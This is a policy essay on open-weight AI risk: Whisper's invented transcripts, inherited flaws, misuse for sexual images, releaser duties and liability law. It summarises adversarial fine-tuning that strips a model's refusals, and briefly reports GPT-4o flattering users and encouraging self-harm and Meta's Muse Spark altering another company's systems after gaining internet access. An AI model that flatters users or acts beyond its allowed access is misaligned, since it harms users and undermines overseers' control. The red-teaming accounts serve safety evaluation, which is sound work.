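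Some users can't check whether captions are accurate. Christian Vogler, who is deaf and directs a technology programme at Gallaudet University, told Burke and Schellmann that deaf people have no way to recognise invented sentences in captions. A deaf viewer could read and understand Koenecke and colleagues' paper and still not know which sentences in a programme's captions are false. Another captioning service or a human interpreter would help, but the viewer rarely chooses the service.

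### What a host can do

A site that only stores Whisper's files can put the warning next to the download button, link adapted models to the original, and remove models designed for abuse. Most of this is easy for one model but harder for the more than a million on Hugging Face, where much of the work would have to be automated.

Hosts handle Whisper's warning differently. Microsoft's catalogue entry for *openai-whisper-large*, an earlier version, repeats the advice to be cautious in high-risk domains. Its entry for the newer *openai-whisper-large-v3* has a summary written by ChatGPT and refers readers to the original card for the model's limitations. NVIDIA links to OpenAI's card, describes its version as ready for commercial use, and states that anyone who downloads a model assumes the risk of harm from its output. The patient has not downloaded anything, so that statement neither protects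 them nor prevents the error.

A cloud company that runs the model for customers can do more. It can put a voice detector in front of Whisper for every customer, notice repeated misuse and suspend accounts. Neither kind of host can repair or recall a copy on someone else's computer, no matter how good the warning is.

### A flaw passed on through training

Developers have trained several speech models on an older model's transcripts. OpenAI trained Whisper large-v3 on 1 million hours of ordinary labelled audio and 4 million hours transcribed by its predecessor, large-v2. Other developers have trained smaller or more specialised models, including Distil-Whisper and the Japanese Kotoba-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts.

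Zolkepli argues that the usual way of cleaning these transcripts hides the flaw. A developer runs Whisper on many recordings and deletes the transcripts that look wrong, including the invented ones. The new model learns from examples where Whisper was right. It never sees a silent recording with an empty transcript, so nothing teaches it to leave the transcript blank. Its developer may look through the training data, find no invented transcripts and conclude that the problem is gone.

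This mechanism is plausible, but Zolkepli did not test Distil-Whisper or Kotoba-Whisper, so the paper does not establish how much of the flaw they inherited. The evidence is direct for models that start from Whisper's weights. Mesolitica's fine-tuned version of large-v2 still wrote words on 69.7 percent of music clips, even though the company had added audio without speech to the training data. Adaptation can also worsen a related problem, in which Whisper sometimes repeats a word many times. On a test of repeated speech, a compressed version called turbo produced at least 18 times as many repetitions as the speaker in the worst 5 percent of cases. The full model showed no such excess at the same percentile. A company using turbo would therefore underestimate the danger if it relied on figures for the full model.

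A downstream developer can find an inherited flaw with the right test, but an obvious test may miss it. Zolkepli searched several collections of recordings for clips on which Whisper large-v3 wrote words when there was no speech or got stuck repeating itself. The model failed on 54.7 percent of clips from a collection of noisy YouTube audio and 0.05 percent of clips from parliamentary speeches. If another model had inherited those rates, testing it on five random YouTube clips would have about a 98 percent chance of revealing the flaw, while testing it on 200 parliamentary clips would have only a 10 percent chance. The most useful warning would therefore name the older model and recommend testing on silence and noise. Without that information, a developer may run a long test on audio that rarely triggers the flaw.

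The developer of the derived model can add silent recordings to the training data and retrain, as NVIDIA says it did with its Canary model. But each derived model has its own weights, so even if OpenAI released a perfect version of Whisper, models derived from the old version would keep their flaws until someone retrained them.

### When the reader is the danger

A person who wants to make sexual images of a classmate gets no reason not to from a warning that an image model can produce them, and the warning might even help the person choose a model. The misuser could prevent the whole harm at no expense by not making the images, but is unwilling to.

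*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Adults are victims too, including the people in the intimate pictures that led San Francisco's city attorney to sue. Victims did not need to have used an AI model or even heard of one, because the misuser needed only a photograph.

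The person pictured can ask websites to remove the images, report whoever made them, and perhaps sue. These steps come after the harm, when other people may already have saved copies. Even if the person had read the model card, they could have avoided the risk only by never appearing in a photograph. A warning cannot settle whether the releaser should be liable to them for damages.

Technical safeguards would be a better answer than warnings if they lasted, but with enough further training, someone can remove them from any open-weight model. A separate program that blocks harmful requests or images is even easier to defeat, because anyone running the model can switch it off. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the original training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds that this works best for whole technical fields, such as biology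 relevant to weapons, where someone seeking to misuse the model would have to teach it a great deal. It works less well for simpler tendencies, such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests. Safeguards can still discourage people with little skill or patience, but a releaser can't count on them to stop someone determined.

Companies can limit misuse without the misuser's cooperation. Hugging Face can delete a model made for sexual images, a cloud company can close the misuser's account, and a social network can block the pictures.

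### Whether safety depends on where a model is used

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best-known argument that defences against misuse must mostly be outside the model, where people can see how someone is using its output. Suppose somebody asks a model to write an email inviting customers to follow a link. The email is harmless if the link leads to a shop and criminal if it leads to a page that steals passwords. The model receives only the request, so to reliably avoid helping criminals it would have to refuse to write such emails for everyone, whereas an email filter can examine the link.

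The argument gives good reasons to rely on a hospital for some things. Only the hospital knows whether Ergo is editing old code or live prescriptions, who checks the result, and how many patients could be affected. Amazon could not have written one safeguard that suited both a student's exercise and a pharmacy. The same is true of Zolkepli's repair, where the right balance between invented and missing words depends on the patients and their languages.

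But Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse. They think their argument applies less strongly to accidents, and they exclude overreliance on flawed models for medical advice, where they agree that studying the model makes sense. Whisper's invented text is much closer to that excluded category. It appears in every setting with enough silence, so it would be wasteful for every company to find and fix the flaw separately. If 500 companies each spent $20,000 on a fix, they would pay $10 million in total, and OpenAI could probably do the work once for much less. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves refer to the least-cost-avoider principle, which assigns responsibility to whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. When every copy of a model shares a flaw, that will often be the releaser.

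For the sexual images, the person deploying the model is the one misusing it, so relying on the deployer to prevent the misuse makes no sense. Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models add a substantial risk here beyond what people could already do. A model cannot detect whether the person pictured consented. It could refuse to make any nude images, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is a worthwhile restriction, but they note that developers can enforce it mainly on closed models.

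The essay also says that anyone who hosts a model for others should monitor and report misuse. This would cover a cloud company running Ergo but not a private copy on a home computer. The essay acknowledges that defences outside the model place a great burden on the rest of society, and says developers should, morally, bear some of it. It therefore supports giving deployers and hosts duties, but not freeing releasers from theirs.

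Cullen's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), objects to the sweeping title of the piece it answers and argues that some precautions belong in the model and others in the product or the place of use. Slater cites Narayanan and Kapoor in favour of matching duties to control, and also uses a milder version of the claim, that safety is "not solely" a property of the model. This version is easier to defend and allows each precaution to be assigned on its merits.

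### Multiplying the chances

A simple formula can combine these obstacles. For a given risk and a given party, the share of harm that a disclosure averts is:

share averted = K × D × R × J × A × E

- K is the chance that the releaser knows of the risk and discloses it.
- D is the chance that the disclosure reaches the party.
- R is the chance that the party reads it.
- J is the chance that the party judges the risk correctly.
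- A is the chance that the party is able and willing to act.
- E is the share of the harm that the action prevents.

Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the steps do not have to be independent. The harm is what would have happened without the disclosure, so it excludes errors a doctor would have caught anyway. If all six values are 0.9, the disclosure averts only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the harm.

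The values below are illustrative. No study has measured the whole chain for any of these cases.

| Case and party | K | D | R | J | A | E | Share averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical scribe: its developer | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| Inherited flaw: developer using a derived model | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Sexual images: the misuser | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
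| Sexual images: the person pictured | 1.0 | 0 | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Sexual images: a host that stores the model | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.12 |

For the medical scribe, K is 1 because OpenAI disclosed the flaw. The developer is a professional with a product to build, so its reading rate is set much higher than that of the shoppers who ignored software licences. J is only 0.6 because the card gives no error rate, and E is close to the reduction that Aparin and colleagues achieved. Publishing the error rate and the effect of pauses might raise J to 0.9, which would raise the share of harm averted from 0.31 to 0.46. A perfect warning would set the first four values to 1 and avert 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, of the harm. No improvement to the document could avert the remaining 37 percent.

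With the inherited flaw, the developer is just as competent and has the same repairs available. Only K and D change. K is lower because the derived model's releaser may not know about the flaw, and D is lower because a warning about the original model may not reach the developer. Together these changes reduce the benefit by more than three quarters. Better documents could help a great deal here, since a perfect warning would again avert 0.63.

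A better warning would not change the result for the misuser, because A is zero. The formula may slightly overstate the warning's value here, since it cannot go below zero and a warning that advertises what a model can do might increase the harm. The person pictured never receives the warning, so D is zero and the later steps never happen. The host can prevent some harm, but E is low because saved copies keep working.

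The two immunity bills mainly reward the first factor, publication. Neither would bar a claim over the sexual images. But if a legislature extended immunity in exchange for publication to this kind of misuse, the person pictured would lose a claim against the releaser and receive in return a document that could not have protected them.

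## Duties a releaser could carry before and after release

The immunity bills mainly call for a releaser to describe its model's risks. A law could instead require it to reduce them, for instance by finding out what an attacker could turn the model into, or by publishing a corrected version when somebody finds a flaw. Such duties could protect the patient and the person in a fake picture, who can do little with a warning. But a releaser can perform some of these duties only before it publishes the weights, and others only with help from the companies that host or adapt the model.

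### Matching duties to knowledge and control

California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 shows the problem with a law that assumes people have control they lack. It requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age or birth date during account setup and to pass the user's age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do that because they run the accounts. Many versions of the free operating system Linux come from volunteers and have no central accounts, so those projects might have had to redesign their software. The law also seemed to cover programmers who had only contributed code.

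Slater recounts that legislators revised the text after open-source groups objected. The revision covers complete operating systems and consumer applications but not their components, and it excludes anyone who distributes software under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Slater concludes that duties should reflect what someone knows and controls, which is different from exempting everything open.

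The Californian exclusion would be a poor template for AI models because it depends on the licence. A volunteer Linux project may never have had central accounts, but Amazon had complete control over Ergo until it published the weights. If a permissive licence removed every duty, Amazon could avoid testing Ergo by choosing one. Actual knowledge is a risky standard on its own, since a releaser that runs no tests knows very little. Slater's principle works better for AI if a releaser is responsible for what it could easily have found out. The heaviest duties, starting with testing, would then come before release.

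### Testing what an attacker could make

Tests of a model as released reveal little about what it could do after someone retrains it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore recommends audits with full access to the model, because these audits can estimate the worst harm it could cause after hostile fine-tuning.

OpenAI ran this kind of test before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imitated a skilled attacker who had at least a million dollars to spend on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none of them. Then they trained one version on biology, using expert data and web browsing, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

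OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss models with three open-weight models and with o3, a closed model it had already judged to fall below its "High" threshold. For biology, that threshold means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1. The version retrained for hacking barely improved, and every model failed the simulated network attacks unless it received hints.

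OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the threshold. The company also asked SecureBio, the evaluator METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine the method. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. One result was a new test of laboratory troubleshooting whose answers were not online. The reviewers improved the work, but OpenAI chose them, decided which advice to follow and made the final decision. The think tank Centre for Future Generations objects in *Can open weight models ever be safe* that such decisions rest entirely on developers' judgement, without shared standards.

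This duty mainly reduces catastrophic misuse. It would help the patient only if the releaser also tried harmless changes, such as training on pharmacy records, and checked the doses afterwards. Fully imitating OpenAI's attacker could cost millions of dollars, more than a volunteer could afford, though Amazon could. A volunteer could still try removing the safeguards, since *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* estimates that some attacks take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A law could require the expensive tests only for models whose general abilities approach or exceed those of the best open models.

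The testers may be less inventive than real attackers. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and did not try giving gpt-oss back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had removed from its training data. But they also did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already get.

Comparing each model only with existing ones creates a larger problem. Suppose every new open-weight model scores 4 points above the previous best on a test of dangerous knowledge. Each releaser can truthfully call its contribution small, but after five releases the best score has risen by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend considering absolute risk too, but later releasers still rely on the comparison. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company retrained its Inkling models as an attacker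 might and hired three outside testers. The testers found either no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allowed, or no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models'. A legal duty would also need a fixed limit, set by someone other than the releaser.

### Leaving out dangerous training data

A releaser could also have to remove hazardous material, such as detailed work on dangerous viruses, from the training data before training. Only someone with access to that data can check the removal directly. The public summary that the EU requires would not be enough for this check. Nobel and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act for treating open models leniently without demanding more openness about datasets.

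Filtering training data can be cheap for a company that trains its own model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes a method that used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. On a $100 million training run, that would be less than $1 million. A filtering mistake can cost far more, because the developer may discover it only after training and have to start again. A volunteer who adapts somebody else's model cannot filter its original training data, because the original developer has already chosen it.

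A duty to filter training data targets misuse that requires specialised knowledge, and it can fail even there. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar closed model trained without that halving, and found no substantial difference in their biology scores. Other researchers have greatly reduced models' dangerous knowledge by filtering, so the result evidently depends on how the filtering is done. Both OpenAI's version and the effective ones would satisfy a law that merely required "filtering", so the law should instead require testing the finished model for dangerous knowledge.

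Filtering dangerous information out of a model's training data does not stop the model from using that information if it can look it up. In one experiment, a model with little knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a text containing the answers. Filtering also works poorly against hacking, because repairing a security hole takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it.

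### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model on its own servers or to selected testers, as Mistral did with Large 4. Anyone can verify the release dates, but only a regulator or auditor with access to internal records can check whether the developer looked for problems and fixed them.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, a closed model, shows why a hosted stage is useful. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version.

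Offering a hosted version before releasing the weights reduces accidents more than deliberate misuse, because a criminal can wait for the weights. Customers will probably run far more medication orders than Amazon's testers could, so they are more likely to encounter rare errors, though this helps only if somebody notices and reports them. For Amazon, staging the release mostly means a delay, during which the hosted version can earn money. A volunteer who can't pay for servers could instead share the weights privately with a few trusted testers.

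Some researchers want longer intermediate stages in which the developer keeps part of the model on its own servers or ties it to particular chips. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds these methods immature. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, and sending data back and forth slows the model down.

### Outside audits

CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy West Point, complained in July that public leaderboards rank new models' abilities within hours, while developers measure safety privately against their own standards. A duty to undergo audits would bring in outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify developers' safety claims using confidential information such as training records and staff interviews. These audits would cover both misuse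 and accidents, such as a model giving false medical information.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditors to audits that can rule out significant deception. They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and, as a near-term goal for the leading ones, the second, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

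To be audited, a large company would have to pay the auditors, free up staff and protect its secrets. Volunteers probably could not afford an audit, but once they release a model's weights, any researcher can examine it without asking. This examination comes too late to stop the release, and the researcher still cannot see the training data or the tests the developer kept private.

Audits can turn into box-ticking, and a company can shop around for a lenient auditor. Their findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues point out that changes to a hosted system can make a conclusion misleading within days, so they want continuous monitoring. Findings about an open model's original weights last longer because those weights never change. But nobody can monitor the private copies, and an audit of Ergo would not cover the hospital's fine-tuned agent.

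### Duties after release

Once the weights are public, the releaser controls its own web page, its contracts and any future versions. Five duties fit within those limits:

| Duty | Who can check | What it mainly reduces | Cost to a large company | Cost to a volunteer project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact point for flaws | Anyone who sends a report | Accidents | Staff to investigate reports | An email address and time to read |
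| Notices and corrected versions | Anyone who visits the page | Accidents | Retraining and new tests | Little for a notice, often too much for retraining |
| Incident reports | The agency that receives them | Repeated accidents and misuse | Legal and technical staff | Little, if the form is short |
| Record-keeping | An auditor or a court | No harm directly, but it exposes other failures | Small | Small, if the host keeps old versions |
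| Withdrawal | Anyone, for public pages | Casual misuse | Lost business | Almost nothing |

A contact point fails if nobody reads the messages, or if people who find flaws fear that the company will sue them. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith safety researchers and auditors who follow established practices. Unlike the immunity bills, this would protect the people who look for flaws instead of the company that released the model.

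If the software company told Amazon about the confusion over units, Amazon could retrain Ergo and publish a corrected version with a notice explaining the change. The software company would then have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new weights, test the agent again and persuade the hospital to install the updated agent. A law requiring Amazon to offer the correction should therefore also require the software company and the hospital to install it once they receive the notice.

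Incident reports have a similar problem, because the releaser is often the last to hear of an accident, while the hospital knows about the overdose first. A sensible rule would require the hospital or the software company to report the accident to an agency and send Amazon a copy. Amazon would then have to tell other users. If only Amazon had to report, the agency might hear of very few accidents, and a releaser that investigated carefully would look more dangerous than one that ignored complaints.

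Records make the other duties enforceable. Amazon could be required to keep each version of the weights, its test results and its reasons for releasing the model. Storing the files costs very little. Investigators could then compare the hospital's agent with the original, using existing statistical tests that determine from the weights whether two models have a common ancestor. But a cautious company may write down less if it expects a court to read the records.

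### What withdrawal can still achieve

Amazon could delete Ergo from its page, ask Hugging Face to remove reposted copies, and use its separate contracts with large cloud companies to stop them from selling access. These steps would discourage casual misuse but would not affect private copies.

Withdrawing a model can make accidents more likely. If the model card disappears along with the files, a hospital that already uses Ergo can no longer find the warning or the instructions for repairing the model. The releaser should therefore leave the page online with a notice explaining the danger and the alternatives. Withdrawal also does little for customers who depend on the model unless they have a replacement.

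### A European model for open projects

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, passed in 2024, sets security rules for software and connected devices. As Slater notes, it largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and creates lighter duties for "open-source software stewards". A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use, so individual volunteers do not qualify.

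A steward must have a written security policy that encourages people to report weaknesses and explains how the project handles them. It must cooperate with the authorities when they ask. To the extent that it takes part in development, it must also report weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting. The authorities can order a steward to correct a failure but cannot fine it.

Manufacturers that sell products have much heavier duties. They must assess the risks, normally provide security updates for at least five years, and send a first warning about an exploited weakness within 24 hours. A manufacturer that finds a weakness in an open-source component must tell whoever maintains it and share any fix it has written. This rule would be especially useful for AI, because the software company would have to tell Amazon what it discovered about Ergo.

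A university laboratory or nonprofit that releases open-weight models could reasonably carry a steward's duties, since a contact point and a written policy cost little. Amazon should not qualify for these lighter duties, because it released Ergo as part of its business and can afford to do more.

Lawmakers would have to adapt the Act for AI models, though. It covers weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, but a model that confuses milligrams with micrograms is dangerous without an attacker. The duty to report exploited weaknesses would also work badly for safeguards, because people remove them so quickly that every releaser would immediately have to report the same problem, which nobody can fix. An AI version should also cover accidental flaws and require reports only of new weaknesses that someone can act on.

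### Duties on hosting platforms

Hosts keep some control over a model after release because they decide what to store and whom to serve. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the United States could enforce a ban on dangerous models through Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. In MacCarthy's view, ordinary users would then find such models as unattractive as other illegal goods on the dark web.

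A milder duty would require a host to display the releaser's notices, copy them to adapted models and act when someone reports a model built for abuse. Regulators could check by reporting a few such models and seeing whether the host acts. This would fit Slater's principle, since a host becomes responsible once it knows about such a model. Similarly, American copyright law generally protects websites that promptly remove infringing files after a valid notice.

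Requiring hosts to find every bad model themselves would be much harder. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that hosts already struggle to identify models that break their rules. Suppose a host stores a million models, of which 1,000 are made for abuse. A scanner that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag 900 abusive models and almost 10,000 harmless ones. Hugging Face could pay people to review them, but a university that hosts a few models for its students might stop hosting them.

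MacCarthy concedes that American law cannot easily reach offshore hosts and proposes cooperation with China and other countries. MacCarthy also argues that governments ban guns and pirated films even though some people evade the bans. The comparison works well for fake sexual images, because many of the people who make them are casual users and each one who gives up spares a victim. It works less well for a biological weapon, because a single determined group that finds a copy of the model could cause the whole disaster.

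### Protection for passing a test

A legislature could offer releasers legal protection on the condition that they act safely. In *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024), submitted to NTIA in March 2024, the American advocacy group proposed that open models which pass testing and certification before release should face only the lenient liability that applies to traditional software. Certification would be optional, but developers who declined it would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harm.

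Suppose the certifier allowed at most 2 errors in 2,000 medication orders. Ergo made 38 errors, so it would fail, and Amazon would have to improve it to gain protection. Under the RISE Act, Amazon could qualify for protection by publishing those 38 errors.

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in California in 2025. As introduced, the bill would have had the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some claims for injury and property damage.

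Both proposals would need to specify which version of a model the certificate covers. A test of Ergo would not establish that the software company's agent is safe, so the protection should not extend to errors that the fine-tuning introduced. Certification would also be hardest for volunteers to afford, and without it they would face the strictest liability. Garcia and colleagues want rules to take account of a developer's computing power and whether a project is commercial, which could justify free or simpler tests for small releasers.

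The main objection is that certifiers may become lax. If Amazon chooses and pays its certifier, a strict one may lose the business to a lenient rival, and competition between approved organisations could lower standards across all of them. The victims of a bad certificate would lose much of their legal protection despite having no say in who issued it.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, reported in 2013, suggests that this danger is real and that better rules can reduce it. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the regulator to assign some auditors at random, pay them from a central fund and re-measure a sample of their readings. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories they inspected polluted less.

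Measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI model, but the same rules could apply. A state could assign certifiers itself and have a second laboratory repeat some tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They base this body on the board that has supervised American accounting firms since the corporate scandals of the early 2000s.

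### The American framework and open models

The United States has begun testing the most capable closed models before release, but has exempted open-weight models. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, agencies had to create a voluntary review by 1 August and to develop classified tests. The White House presented the resulting framework to AI companies in early August. In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) cited three unnamed people who said the framework would not apply to open-weight models. In *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, Hess (2026) described the exemption as covering open-weight models made by American companies.

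Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework also expressly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. Officials were considering separate tools for Chinese models, such as trade restrictions. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so these details come from people who had seen or discussed it.

For closed models, the review may be voluntary only in name. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies noticed when the government used export controls on 12 June to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The think tank worries that a secret system lets a president favour some companies and punish others. That is a good reason to want public rules and court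 review, but it applies equally to open and closed models.

A check before release matters more for Ergo than for GPT-5.6 because Amazon cannot recall Ergo, so the exemption reverses the order that Slater's principle suggests. Open models lagged behind the best closed ones when the White House wrote the framework, which might have justified leaving them out, but the gap now varies by test. Amazon reported in December that Ergo scored 74.2 percent on the programming test DeepSWE, ahead of the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3 percent) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2 percent). On a test of scientific computing work, Ergo scored only 21.3 percent, against their 61.2 and 67.9 percent. Neither test measures hacking, the framework's main focus, so a reviewer would have to test Ergo for that directly.

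MacCarthy thinks the exemption makes little sense and gives an example from Meta. During a security test, a testing firm's mistake gave Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would exempt it from the review.

In OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues removed the model's safeguards and then measured what it could do. A government reviewer could do the same with Ergo and advise Amazon before the release. This kind of test answers one defence of the exemption, which is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. It is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. The company that hosts a closed model can watch for this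 and close the account.

Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that US open-weight models exempt from White House review might face review later if their abilities advanced sharply. If the advance became apparent only after release, both the government and everyone who had already downloaded the weights could test them.

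## Liability rules for releasers and their effect on open release

If a releaser neglects its duty to test a model or answer reports of flaws, a regulator may not notice, but liability lets the people harmed sue the releaser. Lawmakers could choose negligence, liability for defective products, strict liability for catastrophes, or compulsory insurance and compensation funds. These options differ mainly in what a victim must prove and in who pays when someone else has altered the model.

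Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported in October that the White House preferred lawsuits to new safety rules, although experts doubted that existing law covers agents that go rogue. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who will pay. If lawsuits replace regulation, a law that grants immunity in exchange for disclosure would remove much of the remaining protection.

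### Negligence

To win a negligence case, the patient in the Ergo example must show that Amazon failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the overdose. Amazon could not defend itself just by pointing out that other releasers skip the same tests. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar defense in 1932, in a case about two tugs that lost their coal barges in a 1928 storm off New Jersey because their captains had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The RISE Act's peer standard, by contrast, would protect a careless releaser if the rest of the industry were equally careless.

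Amazon may still be liable after someone else modifies Ergo. American courts usually hold a careless party responsible for later events it could have foreseen, and Amazon can easily foresee that companies will fine-tune the model. Judges are more reluctant to do so when the later event is a crime. After a chemical attack, the victims' families would argue that the release was careless because it risked such a crime. They would have a reasonable case if Amazon's own tests had shown that Ergo could help make the weapon, and a much weaker one otherwise.

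Senators were negotiating a federal duty of care in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the bill would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. A statutory duty could spare victims from having to argue that a releaser owes strangers any care. But the bill would also override state AI laws, and most American negligence law is state law. Unless the drafters preserve ordinary lawsuits, victims could end up with fewer claims than they have now.

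### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

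A patient would struggle to find a defect among a model's trillion parameters, so the directive makes defects easier to prove. Once the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order Amazon to hand over relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if Amazon refuses. The court must also presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. Amazon can try to rebut these presumptions.

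The software company sells the agent under its own name, so the directive makes it liable for the whole product, including a flaw that came with Ergo. Amazon is also liable if Ergo was a defective component, unless Amazon shows that the flaw probably did not exist when it released the weights. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service also counts as a manufacturer. A hospital that heavily fine-tuned Ergo could therefore be liable to its own patients.

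The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer had released Ergo, the patient could still claim under the directive against the software company, but not against the volunteer. This division is sensible because the company earns the money, chooses the model and can test the finished agent. Amazon would probably not qualify for the exemption, since it released Ergo as part of its business and under a licence that restricts use.

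Amazon released Ergo eight days before the cut-off, so it could argue that the previous directive, from 1985, still governs the original weights. The 1985 text does not mention software. The patient would reply that each later download is a new supply, and a court would have to decide. An agent that the software company first sells in 2027 clearly falls under the new rules.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. A company whose systems an AI agent has hacked therefore cannot claim. The person in a fake sexual image might have a medically recognised psychological injury, which the directive covers, but would also have to persuade a court that a model is defective for doing what its user asked.

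### Whether Europe needs a second law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

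Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October debate in the European Parliament in which Socialists and Greens demanded new liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. The Product Liability Directive will already treat much defective AI like a defective charger, so the comparison is a weaker argument for new rules than it sounds. Van Sparrentak's better argument is that a new law should cover testing and development, since an agent can hack a company before its developer has put any product on the market.

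Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has similarly called the Act sufficient for the risks from autonomous agents. But the Act mainly regulates and fines companies, and the fines do not compensate the hacked company. The dispute does not follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, told Jahangir that the members who see gaps in the law include Axel Voss, a German from Kokalari's political group.

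A revived directive would help most where the Product Liability Directive does not apply. For example, the hacked company could demand records from the developer. The revived directive would help much less if the attacker had run a private copy of an open-weight model, because the releaser would have no records of what that copy did.

### American bills on defective AI

American courts have decided many cases about altered products, often machines without their safety guards. In 1980, New York's highest court ruled on a plastic-moulding machine that injured a teenager's hand after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even if the change was foreseeable, because the machine had been safe when it left the factory. In 1986, the same court let a claim go ahead over a forklift whose maker had deliberately made the overhead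 guard removable. In 1998, after a shop worker lost a hand in a meat grinder without its guard, the court held that a manufacturer may have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard.

A releaser would cite the moulding machine case, since its model refused dangerous requests until somebody stripped the safeguards, while the victims would cite the forklift case, since the releaser knew that anyone could edit the weights it published. The forklift case seems closer, though neither settles the matter. Developers release weights largely so that others can change the model, whereas the employer had to cut through the moulding machine's gate.

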